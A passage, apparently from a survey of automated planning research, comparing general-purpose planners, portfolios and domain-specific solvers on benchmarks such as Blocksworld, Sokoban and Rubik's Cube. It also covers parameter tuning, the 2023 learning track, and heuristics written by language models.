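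The gain from combining planners depends on how different they are. Lequen and colleagues measure the similarity of two planners by dividing the number of instances both solved by the number at least one solved. If two planners each solve 500 instances and have 400 in common, their similarity is 400/600, or 0.67. A pair with low similarity is a promising combination because each planner solves many instances that the other cannot.

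The five highest totals in the museum all belong to portfolios. Mercury did best among the other planners, with 819. But combining methods does not guarantee a better result, since the 2011 version of the portfolio Fast Downward Stone Soup solved 737 instances, fewer than that year's version of LAMA. Levitron differs from Scorpion Maidu by including a *lifted* planner, which works with the action templates directly instead of first writing out every concrete action. This addition let Levitron solve 58 more instances in the museum, but the two had almost identical scores in the 2023 satisficing track.

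Some researchers object that when a portfolio wins, it is hard to tell which component was responsible or what we can learn about planning from the result. The organisers of the 2023 competition allowed portfolios anyway, because they could not find a workable definition of a portfolio. LAMA, for instance, runs several searches with several heuristics, but few people would call it one.

The success of portfolios suggests that no known search method works well in every domain. A portfolio is more general than any of its component planners, but slower than the fastest one on a given problem. If ten planners take short turns on one processor, the portfolio needs at most about ten times as long as the fastest would need alone. This slowdown is a constant factor, like that of planner P in the opening example. The portfolio does not help in a domain where all ten planners scale badly.

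### A general planner with built-in domain knowledge

Lequen and colleagues left SGPlan, a well-known family of planners, out of the museum. They inspected the source code of its 2008 entry and confirmed that it had competed unfairly by relying on domain-specific knowledge. The planner poster of the 2008 International Planning Competition describes SGPlan 6 as partitioning a problem into subproblems, which is an entirely general approach.

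A planner can recognize a familiar domain, for example by its names or its number of action templates, and switch to a special procedure, while using ordinary search everywhere else. It would still accept every PDDL task, and its results would look like those of a planner that has uneven strengths but no special procedures, such as System R. SGPlan 6's score did not reveal this practice. In the official results of the 2008 International Planning Competition, it had 139.64 points in the satisficing track, compared with 235.58 for LAMA and 175.73 for the baseline planner.

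Finding such shortcuts reliably requires reading the code. The 2008 International Planning Competition was the first to require all competitors to publish their code, so that other researchers could check the results. Lequen and colleagues base the exclusion on the 2008 entry, so their inspection does not show what earlier versions of SGPlan did.

Secret test domains are another protection, but they work only if the domains are really new. Replacing all names with random words would stop a planner that recognizes a domain by the word "truck", but not one that recognizes it by counting actions. Neither measure prevents the less deliberate specialization that occurs when developers keep the methods and settings that happen to work on the problems they test on.

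### How the choice of problems affects the results

Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, looked for this kind of specialization by running 13 versions of seven planners on 2,057 problems. They asked the developers which domains they had used during development, then compared results on those domains with results on all the others. Eight of the nine planner versions in this comparison did significantly better on their development problems. Excluding timeouts, for instance, the version labelled H solved 52 of 61 development problems (85%) but only 234 of 889 others (26%).

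The difference is large, but it does not prove that the developers had tailored their planners, because they may also have chosen easier problems. A better test would check whether the other planners also did better on the same problems. Howe and Dahlman doubt that the developers' short lists were complete.

A second experiment tested how much a ranking depends on which domains are used. Howe and Dahlman drew a random set of domains ten times and ranked the 13 versions each time by the number of problems solved. With five domains per draw, one version ranked ahead of the other in all ten draws for only 21 of the 78 possible pairs (27%). With 30 domains, about half of those available, this rose to 44 pairs (56%).

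Competitions often use about as many domains as the smaller of these samples, or fewer, so close results in them mean little. But the experiment may exaggerate how unreliable such results are, because its domains contained very different numbers of problems and some of the pairs were versions of the same planner, which would be expected to perform similarly.

The third experiment changed only the order of the text. A PDDL file for the delivery domain could list the loading action before the driving action, or mention the road before the truck's position, without changing the task. Howe and Dahlman produced ten random reorderings of each of 410 problems from the 2000 competition. A planner that ignored the order would solve a problem in every ordering or in none. Each of the 13 planner versions solved at least 14 problems in some orderings but not others, and the two most sensitive did so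 for 167.

Some of these mixed results could be due to chance, since at least one of the planners, HSP, uses random restarts. But the order of actions in the file can also affect a deterministic planner, which needs a rule for choosing between equally promising actions and may take the first one listed. A developer who tests on one version of a domain can therefore benefit from how somebody happened to write it.

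### Tasks without any domain

If the familiar domains favour certain planners, one alternative is to generate tasks at random. Rintanen (2004) did this in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, using tasks of 20, 40 and 60 facts. Each action has three random preconditions, each requiring a fact to be true or false, and sets two facts to new values. The goal is to reverse the initial value of every fact.

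Bylander's earlier random tasks had a flaw that makes many of them impossible for an uninteresting reason. Suppose there are *n* facts and *c* times as many actions. An action sets a particular fact to its goal value with probability 1/*n*, because it affects two of the *n* facts and picks the right value half the time. The probability that no action does so is

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*cn*) ≈ e^(−*c*),

so about *n* · e^(−*c*) of the goals are unreachable on average. With 60 facts and 180 actions, that is about three. As *n* grows with *c* fixed, almost every task has at least one unreachable goal. Rintanen avoided this in one set of tasks by making sure that the actions set each fact to true and to false about equally often.

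In this set, the hardest tasks had about twice as many actions as facts. Tasks with fewer actions usually had no plan, and tasks with many more had so many plans that finding one was easy. Rintanen gave the planners FF, LPG and SP ten minutes for each task. SP translates the task into a satisfiability problem.

With 20 facts, FF solved nearly all of the solvable tasks. With 40, it solved 4.3% of the hardest ones and missed about a tenth of those with six actions per fact, which are very easy. The 40-fact rates may overstate FF's performance, because they count only tasks that SP could solve. FF's success with 20 facts is less impressive than it seems, because 20 facts allow only about a million states, few enough to search exhaustively, while 40 allow about a trillion.

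Rintanen, who helped develop SP, attributes its advantage to how satisfiability algorithms reason. They can rule out a huge number of states at once by proving that no plan gives a certain fact a certain value at a certain step, whereas FF has to go through the states one by one when its heuristic fails. Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014) later generated other families of hard tasks in *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*. They also found large differences between leading planners, and that difficulty grew exponentially even among very small tasks.

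The ranking can reverse on competition domains. Madagascar-pC, a satisfiability-based planner from 2014, solved 380 instances in the museum, 157 fewer than FF. Madagascar-pC is a different program from SP, which according to Rintanen was about as efficient on the standard domains as planners designed for them. Still, the comparison makes it hard to call either approach more general without specifying the tasks.

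Rintanen criticizes the standard domains because simple programs can solve many of them in low polynomial time, and argues that this has distorted researchers' opinions about which algorithms are good. This criticism fits Helmert's and Hoffmann's results on the structure of these domains. It is less clear whether random tasks are a fairer test. Rintanen suggests that a difficult practical problem may resemble a random one once a planner has exploited its obvious regularities, but offers no measurements of this. Rintanen also notes that some algorithms designed for random satisfiability problems perform very poorly on practical ones. Random tasks are good evidence that FF does not work on everything, but they provide little evidence of how often it would perform poorly for its users.

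### Domains taken from applications

The organisers of the 2004 competition tried to answer such criticism by drawing problems from real applications. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (Hoffmann and Edelkamp, 2005) lists five: the airport, pipeline, deadlock and power-supply problems that Helmert classified, and the problem of setting up applications on mobile devices.

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the set of domains to be varied as well as realistic. Five of the seven domains in the 1998 competition were variants of transportation, as were three of the six in 2002. The new domains included types that were rare in Hoffmann's earlier classification. The organisers also tried to keep the difficult parts of each application when they translated it into plain STRIPS. In the STRIPS version of the lift domain from 2000, by contrast, the planner could decide whether passengers got in or out, which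 made the task much less like controlling a real lift.

The benchmarks were only partly realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues admit that they simplified the pipeline domain so drastically that they could just as well have invented it. They had to choose problems that existing planners could read and at least partly solve, so any benchmark depends on the methods of its time. They also concede that nobody can formally prove one set of benchmarks better than another.

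In the museum's rescaled versions of these domains, System R solved no instances. The 2008 version of LAMA solved 26, while the 2004 version of Fast Downward, the system on which LAMA is based, solved 61. Over all 42 domains, however, LAMA had a far higher total than Fast Downward.

Nobody repeated the comparison between general planners and hand-written rules on the new domains. Hoffmann and Edelkamp offered a track for hand-coded planners, but no team registered. One reason they give is the work of writing rules, which would have required experts to understand much more complicated domains than before.

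### Planning with numbers

Numeric planning, in which a state can include quantities such as the amount of fuel, also tests how far general methods extend. No program can decide for every numeric task whether a plan exists, because the quantities can make the number of states infinite. The 2023 competition was the first with a numeric planning track, which used 20 domains.

As in the classical tracks, the baseline, an ordinary greedy search with existing heuristics, was hard to beat. None of the six competing planners improved on it in the satisficing track. But the baseline also performed unevenly. In one version of a sailing domain it solved no instances, while one competitor solved instances up to the 14th of 20. Taitler and colleagues expect portfolios to help in numeric planning as well, because no competitor was best everywhere.

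The numeric tracks of the 2026 International Planning Competition had stricter safeguards against tuning. The organisers kept the domains secret until the evaluation. Each team could enter at most two configurations per track, and these had to differ in more than minor parameter settings. One entrant was Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, a family of planners that includes some portfolios.

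ICAPS scheduled a session on the competition's results for 1 July 2026, and Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* confirms that the organisers of the numeric tracks presented their results at the conference. The recap includes no winners or scores, so it does not show whether the new planners did better than the 2023 entrants on unseen domains.

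## General planners against programs written for one problem

The hand-coded planners of 2000 and 2002 still used a general search engine. Someone who writes a program for a single problem can also replace the engine and decide how to represent a state and what counts as one move. Bonet and Geffner, the developers of HSP, acknowledged in 2001 a performance gap between general heuristic planners and specialized solvers. The gap differs greatly between Blocksworld, Sokoban and Rubik's Cube.

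### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld without a robot arm, the only action is to move a clear block (one with nothing on top of it) onto the table or another clear block. A block is *in position* if it and all the blocks below it are where the goal requires, and *misplaced* otherwise. A *constructive move* puts a misplaced block in position.

Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World Revisited*, compared three methods that find a plan without any search:

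- US (unstack, stack) puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up.
- GN1 makes a constructive move whenever there is one. If there is none, it puts any misplaced clear block on the table and looks again.
- GN2 works like GN1, but the block it puts on the table always belongs to a *deadlock*, a group of blocks that are in each other's way, so that at least one of them has to move twice.

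GN1 comes from Gupta and Nau's *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992). In one of their examples, block a is on b, b is on c, and d is on e. The goal is to have a on e, e on b, and d on c. Only c is in position. US moves a, b and d to the table and then builds the towers, which takes six moves. GN1 has no constructive move at first, because d is on e, and b and a are on top of c. If it puts a on the table, four constructive moves then reach the goal, for a total of five. If it puts d on the table instead, it still has no constructive move and must also put a on the table, so the plan takes six moves.

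These plans are never more than twice as long as necessary, because any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once and these methods move it at most twice.

Gupta and Nau guaranteed only that the running time grows no faster than the cube of the problem size. Slaney and Thiébaux made it linear with better bookkeeping. For GN1 the procedure is:

1. Work out once which blocks are in position, and store the answers.
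2. Keep a list of *ready* blocks, which can make a constructive move, and a list of *stuck* blocks, which are clear and misplaced on top of another block but cannot make one.
3. Move a ready block if there is one. Otherwise move a stuck block to the table.
4. Update the lists, and stop when both are empty.

A move can change the status of at most four blocks: the block that moved, the block it was on, and the blocks the goal places on these two. Each update therefore takes the same small amount of time, however many blocks there are.

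In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux (1996) planned for 10,000 blocks in a second. At that rate, 50 blocks would take about 0.005 seconds. In the 2000 competition, System R without added knowledge needed 1,000 seconds for 50 blocks, about 200,000 times as long, probably on a newer computer. TALplanner's hand-written rules removed most of this gap.

Later general planners did better but still failed on some Blocksworld tasks. Of the 102 tasks from the 2000 competition, FF solved 80, the 2008 version of LAMA solved 54 and the 2011 version solved 95. A linear-time method would finish the whole set in about a second. The gap between general planners and dedicated methods very probably grows with the number of blocks, because the version with a robot arm has local minima of unlimited size under *h*+. Dedicated methods avoid these minima because they don't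 use relaxed plans to measure progress.

Finding a *shortest* Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so it is hard for dedicated programs too. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to deadlocks, which was a surprise because researchers had mostly used Blocksworld to illustrate a different problem, actions that undo what earlier actions achieved. A plan has to move at least one block from every deadlock to the table temporarily. In the example, a is in its own way because it stands above b both at the start and in the goal, and a and d are in each other's way. Moving a to the table resolves both deadlocks. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to find the smallest set of blocks that resolves them all.

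Slaney and Thiébaux's optimal algorithm starts with the one-block deadlocks and chooses a smallest set of blocks that covers them. It then runs GN1, allowing only those blocks to make the extra trip to the table. If GN1 gets stuck, the algorithm finds a deadlock it had missed, adds it to the list and tries again. Slaney and Thiébaux say on their web page, *Blocks World*, that their program for optimal plans copes "pretty well" with up to about 150 blocks.

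Helmert and Röger describe tasks in which the top block of a tower must move to the bottom. With 15 blocks, A\* must expand 103 million states even with an almost perfect heuristic. Every block between the original top and bottom blocks is a deadlock by itself, so an algorithm that looks for deadlocks can immediately identify the blocks that have to move twice.

For many purposes, finding the shortest plan is hardly worth the effort. A random problem with 100 blocks typically has about ten towers, and nearly all of its blocks are misplaced. About 40% of the blocks are deadlocks by themselves and must move twice, so any plan needs at least roughly 140 moves. Even US needs fewer than 200, at most about 1.4 times as many as the shortest plan.

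These methods depend heavily on the exact rules. Gupta and Nau point out that a table with limited space requires different algorithms, although finding some plan remains easy. If the blocks also differ in size and a larger one cannot rest on a smaller one, the shortest plan can be exponentially long. With a general planner, the user would only have to change the domain file, though the planner might then solve very few problems.

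### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto goal squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Like general STRIPS planning, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so even a dedicated solver will probably fail on some levels.

Researchers usually test Sokoban solvers on the 90 levels of the XSokoban collection, with 10 minutes per level, and accept any solution. FESS was the first program to solve all 90. In *The FESS Algorithm*, Shoham and Schaeffer report that it took 229 seconds for the whole collection on a 3.7 GHz Xeon processor, and that its solutions had about 18% more pushes than the best known ones. According to *XSokoban* (Meger, 2025), four published solvers can now solve every level, and three of them need less than two minutes per level on a modern desktop processor.

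General planners have struggled with far smaller puzzles. Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, gave two toy levels to Blackbox, one of the winners of the 1998 competition. It solved the level with one box in a few seconds but took 90 seconds for the one with two boxes, although there are only 903 ways to place two boxes on its 43 squares. Their own solver, Rolling Stone, needed less than a second for the easiest XSokoban level, where six boxes on 52 squares can be in about 20 million arrangements. (The paper prints a much larger number, which does not match its formula.)

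*Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020) tested FF on versions of Sokoban level 29 with some of its 16 boxes removed. FF failed on every version tested with eight or more boxes. Sokolution, a leading dedicated solver, also failed to solve the full level within 24 hours, but FESS solved it in 50 seconds, and Sokolution now solves it too.

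The best data on growth come from one level outside the XSokoban collection. In *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021) took a known 210-step solution and started the solvers at various distances from its end. The portfolio Fast Downward Stone Soup 2018 won that year's satisficing track.

| Steps from the goal | FF | Stone Soup 2018 | Sokolution |
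|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 minutes | under 21 seconds | under 20 seconds |
| 70 | 2 hours | 5 minutes | under 20 seconds |
| 80 | over 12 hours | 17 minutes | under 20 seconds |
| 100 | | 3 hours | under 20 seconds |
| 120 | | | 52 seconds |
| 140 | | | 22 minutes |
| 150 | | | 4 hours |

The general planner, Stone Soup, exceeded 12 hours at 110 steps, and the dedicated solver, Sokolution, at 160. At 100 steps, Stone Soup took more than 500 times as long as Sokolution, so the gap was clearly growing up to that point. But Sokolution's running time eventually grew exponentially too, and by the end ten more steps multiplied it by about 11. Its knowledge of Sokoban let it get only about 50 steps further than Stone Soup within 12 hours. Feng and colleagues estimate that Sokolution would need 682 days for the full 210 steps, which is probably too low because they assume that every further ten steps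 only quadruple the time.

### What the Sokoban programs know

Rolling Stone's development gives a rough idea of which knowledge helped. Junghanns and Schaeffer added features one at a time to a standard search and counted the XSokoban levels it solved. They stopped each search after 20 million positions, which took one to three hours on a 195 MHz processor.

| Feature added | What it does | Levels solved |
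|---|---|---|
| Matching | assigns each box its own goal square and adds up the distances | 0 |
| Transposition table | remembers positions already searched | 5 |
| Move ordering | tries promising pushes first | 4 |
| Deadlock tables | list small arrangements of boxes and walls that are unsolvable | 5 |
| Tunnel macros | push a box through a narrow passage in one move | 6 |
| Goal macros | push a box from the entrance of the goal area to its final square in one move, ignoring all other moves | 17 |
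| Goal cuts | also ignore alternatives to the pushes that brought the box to the entrance | 24 |
| Pattern search | finds groups of boxes that obstruct each other | 48 |
| Relevance cuts | skip pushes unrelated to the preceding ones | 50 |
| Overestimation | combines penalties for obstructions, even if the total may be too high | 54 |
| Random restarts | start again with a different order of moves | 57 |

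These numbers depend on the order in which the features were added, since a feature's effect varies with what is already in the program. Matching solved no levels by itself, but the finished program would have solved none without it. Still, the two largest gains came from adding knowledge about the goal area and about deadlocks. Goal macros reduced the search on level 55 from more than 20 million positions to 333.

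Pattern search finds deadlocks during play. After a push, the program searches for a solution to the maze with only the pushed box in it. If that solution passes through a square occupied by another box in the actual position, the program adds that box and searches again. If there is no solution, the boxes included so far form a deadlock, and the program rejects every later position that contains the same group. With pattern search, Rolling Stone solved level 53 after examining 22,310 positions, whereas it had previously failed after examining 20 million.

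Junghanns and Schaeffer say that all these techniques can be described without mentioning Sokoban but work only with knowledge of the domain. Supplying that knowledge took a full-time doctoral student three years, with help from a part-time professor and a summer student. Junghanns and Schaeffer also gave up some guarantees. For example, goal macros can remove the only solution.

FESS knows more about the layout of the maze. It describes each position by four numbers, or *features*:

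- how many boxes are on goal squares, counting only those that arrived in a workable order
- how many separate regions the boxes divide the maze into
- how many links between rooms the boxes obstruct
- how many boxes are in areas that the growing pile of finished boxes will soon cut off

Positions with the same four numbers share a cell. FESS visits the occupied cells in turn and tries the most promising new move from each, so it keeps exploring positions that are good in one respect and poor in another. LAMA's separate queues serve a similar purpose. FESS also treats any series of pushes to one box as a single move, which shortens the solution to level 1 from 97 pushes to nine moves.

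FESS solved 70 levels and weighted A\* solved 65 when each used only the packing feature. The knowledge in the other features therefore mattered more than the choice between these two search methods.

A delete relaxation recovers some of this knowledge. If every box has to reach a goal square, the relaxation detects that a box in a corner is lost, because no action can push it out. But it can miss the problem when two boxes are against the same wall and there is only one goal square along it. Neither box can leave the wall, so the level is unsolvable. In the relaxed task, the goal square stays free after the first box arrives, so the second box can go there too. FF's estimate is therefore finite, and the planner may search beyond this position for hours. Rolling Stone's matching detects the problem at once, because it gives each box a different goal square.

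Meger warns that the XSokoban levels favour the dedicated solvers. The goal squares in these levels are always together in a corner or a single room, and many solvers have special algorithms for that arrangement. On a more varied collection, no solver solves every level.

Solving Sokoban optimally is much harder. The dedicated solver in *Improved Heuristic and Tie-Breaking for Optimally Solving Sokoban* (Pereira, Holte and colleagues, 2016) found provably shortest solutions for 28 of the 90 levels, up from 20. It uses *pattern databases*, tables of exact distances in a simplified puzzle that tracks only some of the pieces. To use them, the program finds squares that every box from one part of the maze must cross and treats them as intermediate goals. Pereira and colleagues report that no domain-independent heuristic of this type can optimally solve even the easiest level. The dedicated heuristic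 can also be very inaccurate. It estimates 100 pushes for level 50, where the best known solution has 370.

A better description of Sokoban can help a general planner. Botea, Müller and Schaeffer divided the maze into rooms and tunnels, worked out the moves within each room in advance, and left TLPlan to plan only how to move boxes between them. This considerably reduced the planning effort, but according to Shoham and Schaeffer the approach worked for only 10 levels, because the number of box arrangements grows exponentially with the size of a room.

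### Rubik's Cube

How a person describes Rubik's Cube can matter more than the choice of heuristic. The cube has 20 movable pieces, eight corners and twelve edges, and about 4 × 10^19 states. In 1997 Richard Korf chose sets of pieces for pattern databases that could guide an optimal search. General planners can use these databases too, with patterns that either a person or the planner chooses.

Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues (2023), in *On Solving the Rubik's Cube with Domain-Independent Planners Using Standard Representations*, compared two encodings of the cube on the same 200 scrambles. One was a PDDL description that they wrote themselves. The other used SAS+, a planning formalism in which a variable can have many values, and had one variable for each piece. Both allowed quarter turns and half turns. The planners used A\* with 30 minutes and 3.5 GB of memory per task, and solved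 these numbers of scrambles:

| Heuristic | SAS+ | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 65 |
| FF | 123 | 113 |
| Hand-chosen patterns, based on Korf's | 123 | 78 |
| Automatically chosen patterns of up to three variables | 120 | 73 |
| Merge-and-shrink, another simplification method | 90 | 95 |

Every plan in this table was as short as possible, although FF's heuristic can overestimate and does not guarantee this.

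With the SAS+ encoding, FF's general heuristic did as well as pattern databases based on an expert's knowledge of the Rubik's Cube. The PDDL encoding barely affected FF but made the pattern databases almost useless. Fast Downward translated the PDDL file into 480 true-or-false variables, whereas the SAS+ version has 20 variables with 24 values each. A pattern database over three variables can therefore have up to 24^3 = 13,824 entries in SAS+ but only 2^3 = 8 in the translated PDDL, which is too few to hold much information about the cube.

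The choice of moves also affects the results. When Muppasani and colleagues left half turns out of the PDDL version, so that each half turn took two actions, the FF heuristic solved 104 of the same scrambles instead of 113.

DeepCubeA, which learned its heuristic for the cube through training, solved all 200 scrambles. Only 18% of its solutions were as short as possible, but that figure is misleading because it had trained with quarter turns only. On another 200 scrambles, where a half turn counted as two moves, 78.5% of its solutions were optimal. Even with the better encoding, the general planners solved far fewer cubes than DeepCubeA. Part of the difference may be that DeepCubeA did not have to prove that its solutions were the shortest. Having to prove this also accounted for part of the difference for the optimal planners in Zenotravel.

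### Which knowledge general heuristics miss

The comparisons differ in hardware, date and test problems, so the table gives only a rough picture.

| Problem | Plan required | Specialized solver or knowledge | General method | How the gap behaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | any | 10,000 blocks in a second | System R: 50 blocks in 1,000 seconds | very probably grows with the number of blocks |
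| Blocksworld | shortest | up to about 150 blocks | A\* with a nearly perfect heuristic: 103 million states for 15 blocks in one type of task | grows exponentially in that type of task |
| Sokoban | any | Sokolution: under 20 seconds at 100 steps from the goal | Stone Soup 2018: 3 hours | grows at first, but both become exponential |
| Sokoban | shortest | 28 of 90 levels | general pattern databases: not even the easiest level | unknown |
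| Rubik's Cube | shortest | hand-chosen patterns: 123 of 200 scrambles with SAS+, 78 with PDDL | FF heuristic: 123 with SAS+, 113 with PDDL | depends mainly on the encoding |

Heuristics based on the delete relaxation ignore competition for space, which is their most damaging omission. They miss many of the conflicts that make Sokoban levels unsolvable and Blocksworld towers awkward to rebuild. A program written for one of these problems can match boxes to goal squares, or check which blocks are in each other's way, with little computation, but someone must first recognize that these are the right things to check.

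General planners also have difficulty finding a safe order in which to achieve goals. In Blocksworld the goal implies the order, because a tower has to be built from the bottom up, and landmarks or FF's goal ordering can recover some of that order. In Sokoban the goal doesn't specify which box belongs on which square. The safe order depends on the shape of the maze, and FESS finds it with a separate search backwards from the finished position.

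The missing knowledge about Rubik's Cube is more basic. A person sees that a corner piece is one object that is always in exactly one place. The PDDL version split this fact into many separate true-or-false statements, and the translation did not recombine them. A planner with a better translator might recover the fact without any advice about cubes.

Some of the specialized knowledge is about how the puzzles are laid out rather than the rules. Rolling Stone's goal macros, one of the program's most valuable features, rely on goal squares being grouped in an area with few entrances. The macros would be of little use if the goal squares were scattered around the maze, even though the rules of Sokoban would be the same.

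## Experiments that add domain knowledge by tuning, learning or language models

FF and a dedicated Sokoban solver differ in search method, representation and programming as well as in knowledge, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the knowledge. A better test keeps most of a general planner fixed and adds knowledge of one domain. Researchers have done this by tuning a planner's settings, training it on example tasks, and prompting a language model to write a heuristic. The improvement is an estimate of how much performance the planner loses without that knowledge.

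### Tuning the settings for one domain

Every planner contains choices that its developers made because they worked well on average, such as how much randomness to use or when to restart the search. In *Automatic Generation of Efficient Domain-Optimized Planners from Generic Parametrized Planners*, Vallati, Fawcett and colleagues turned these choices into 62 adjustable parameters for LPG, the general planner that solved the most problems in 2002. The parameters have about 6.5 × 10^17 possible combinations. A separate program, ParamILS, searches for a good combination by making small changes to the settings and keeping those that make LPG faster on a set of training tasks. It sometimes makes a larger random change to avoid getting stuck.

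Vallati and colleagues tuned LPG separately for each of nine domains, then once for all nine together. The shared version serves as a control, separating the gain from improving mediocre default settings from the gain from fitting LPG to a single domain. The table gives average times in seconds on medium-sized tasks, followed by the speed-up of single-domain tuning over the default.

| Domain | Default | Tuned on all nine domains | Tuned on this domain | Speed-up, medium tasks | Speed-up, large tasks |
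|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 105 | 28 | 4.3 | 25 | 10 |
| Depots | 78 | 42 | 5.7 | 14 | 13 |
| Gold-miner | 94 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 59 | 15 |
| Matching-BW | 94 | 42 | 5.6 | 17 | 118 |
| N-Puzzle | 321 | 247 | 31 | 10 | 77 |
| Rovers | 72 | 53 | 21 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Satellite | 64 | 59 | 1.3 | 49 | 5.4 |
| Sokoban | 25 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 21 | 17 |
| Zenotravel | 104 | 58 | 11 | 9 | 101 |

On medium tasks, specialized settings made LPG 17 times as fast as the default settings did in the median domain, and about seven times as fast as the shared settings did. The second figure is the better estimate of how much speed LPG loses by using one configuration for every domain. On large tasks, LPG was about five times as fast with specialized settings as with shared ones in the median domain, but no faster in Gold-miner and Rovers.

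These averages cover only tasks that all three versions solved, so they don't reflect differences in coverage. The largest difference was in Matching-BW, a variant of Blocksworld, where the default solved 16% of the medium tasks, the shared settings 55% and the specialized settings 98%. The default was still much better than randomly chosen settings, solving 84% of a sample of medium tasks from all nine domains, compared with 32%.

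Vallati and colleagues conclude that tuning tends to help more on larger tasks. Their average times only partly support this, since the speed-up over the default rose with task size in four domains and fell in five. In most of these domains, the default's slowdown relative to the tuned version looks more like a constant factor, as with planner P, than a growing one, as with planner Q, though two task sizes are too few to establish a growth rate.

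This gain comes from very little information. Specifying one of LPG's configurations takes about 60 bits, less than storing the word "Blocksworld" as plain text.

In *FD-Autotune*, Fawcett, Helmert and colleagues used the same program to tune 45 parameters of Fast Downward. In five of nine domains, the default version failed on all or nearly all of the 30 test tasks. Tuning helped greatly, often by several orders of magnitude, except in Spanner, a domain in which an agent collects tools on its way to a gate. There, neither the default nor the tuned version solved any test task in 15 minutes.

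The tuned settings are choices between general methods. ParamILS dropped FF's heuristic in four domains and added landmarks in six. For Satellite, it combined two heuristics, one that counts unachieved goals and one based on how the variables depend on each other. None of the settings contains a fact about satellites, so some of the apparent domain knowledge is knowledge of which general method suits the domain. Running several methods in a portfolio can reveal some of this knowledge.

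Fawcett and colleagues also tried tuning for short plans. The versions this produced never outperformed the ones tuned for speed, and many could not solve the test tasks at all. Fawcett and colleagues believe that tuning on easy tasks favoured settings that found good plans for those tasks but were too slow for harder ones.

### Learning from easier tasks

The learning track of the 2023 competition made this problem much more severe. It used ten familiar domains, each with about 100 easy training tasks. According to Taitler and colleagues, an entrant had up to 24 hours in each domain to extract useful knowledge without human help, then 30 minutes for each of 90 new tasks, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Entrants were scored on relative plan cost, with a maximum of 900 points.

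GOFAI, the winner, learned which actions were likely to appear in plans, left out many of the others, and then ran a tuned version of Fast Downward. Vanir learned rules for dividing a task into simple subproblems. The organisers also ran two untrained general planners, LAMA and Fast Downward Stone Soup, and a version of Fast Downward tuned automatically for each domain.

| Domain | LAMA | Stone Soup | Tuned Fast Downward | GOFAI | Vanir |
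|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 47.9 | 49.4 | 31.5 | 46.4 | – |
| Childsnack | 26.2 | 35.4 | 20.2 | 26.5 | – |
| Ferry | 64.0 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 76.3 |
| Floortile | 12.0 | 22.7 | 24.7 | 34.4 | – |
| Miconic | 84.4 | 89.6 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Rovers | 66.8 | 64.0 | 58.1 | 54.4 | 66.1 |
| Satellite | 87.3 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 87.3 |
| Sokoban | 37.7 | 39.0 | 30.8 | 38.4 | 37.7 |
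| Spanner | 30.0 | 60.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | – |
| Transport | 61.4 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 64.5 | – |
| Total | 517.6 | 574.1 | 445.7 | 508.5 | 342.6 |

All six entrants scored below LAMA, which had learned nothing about the domains. GOFAI finished nine points behind LAMA and 66 behind Stone Soup. One entrant, Muninn, was at a disadvantage because its neural networks were designed for graphics processors and had to run without them, but that does not explain the other results.

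The difference in size between the training and test tasks probably explains much more. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which later used the same tasks, reports that the largest Blocksworld task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. In Sokoban, the number of boxes rose from four to 79. LPG's test tasks, by contrast, were only large enough that LPG needed minutes instead of seconds to solve them with its default settings.

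Despite this result, domain knowledge could still help in these domains. LAMA earned less than 60% of the available points, and the organisers wrote a domain-specific solver for each of the ten domains to produce the reference plans. Vanir's rules also clearly beat both general planners in Ferry, although Vanir produced no knowledge for five domains. The learners mainly struggled to find knowledge that still worked on much larger tasks.

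### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can write such knowledge as a program. The method in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* has four steps:

1. Give the model the PDDL file of the domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, and hand-written heuristics for two other domains, Gripper and Logistics, as examples.
2. Send the same request 25 times to obtain 25 heuristics in Python.
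3. Run a greedy search with each heuristic on 99 training tasks, for up to five minutes per task, and keep the one that solves the most.
4. Use that heuristic without changes on the 90 test tasks of the domain.

A bad heuristic can make the search slow, but it cannot produce an invalid plan, because the search program applies the actions itself. Corrêa and colleagues used eight of the ten domains from the learning track. They ran the generated heuristics in Pyperplan, a simple teaching planner written in Python, and compared them with general heuristics both there and in Fast Downward, which is written in much faster C++. The best results came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1:

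| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF, Pyperplan | DeepSeek R1, Pyperplan | FF, Fast Downward | HSP's additive heuristic, Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 27 | 44 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 36 | 33 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 41 | 51 |
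| Total | 243 | 373 | 295 | 324 |

The two Pyperplan columns give the fairest comparison because only the heuristic differs between them. R1's heuristics solved 130 more tasks than FF's, and 112 of these were in Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport.

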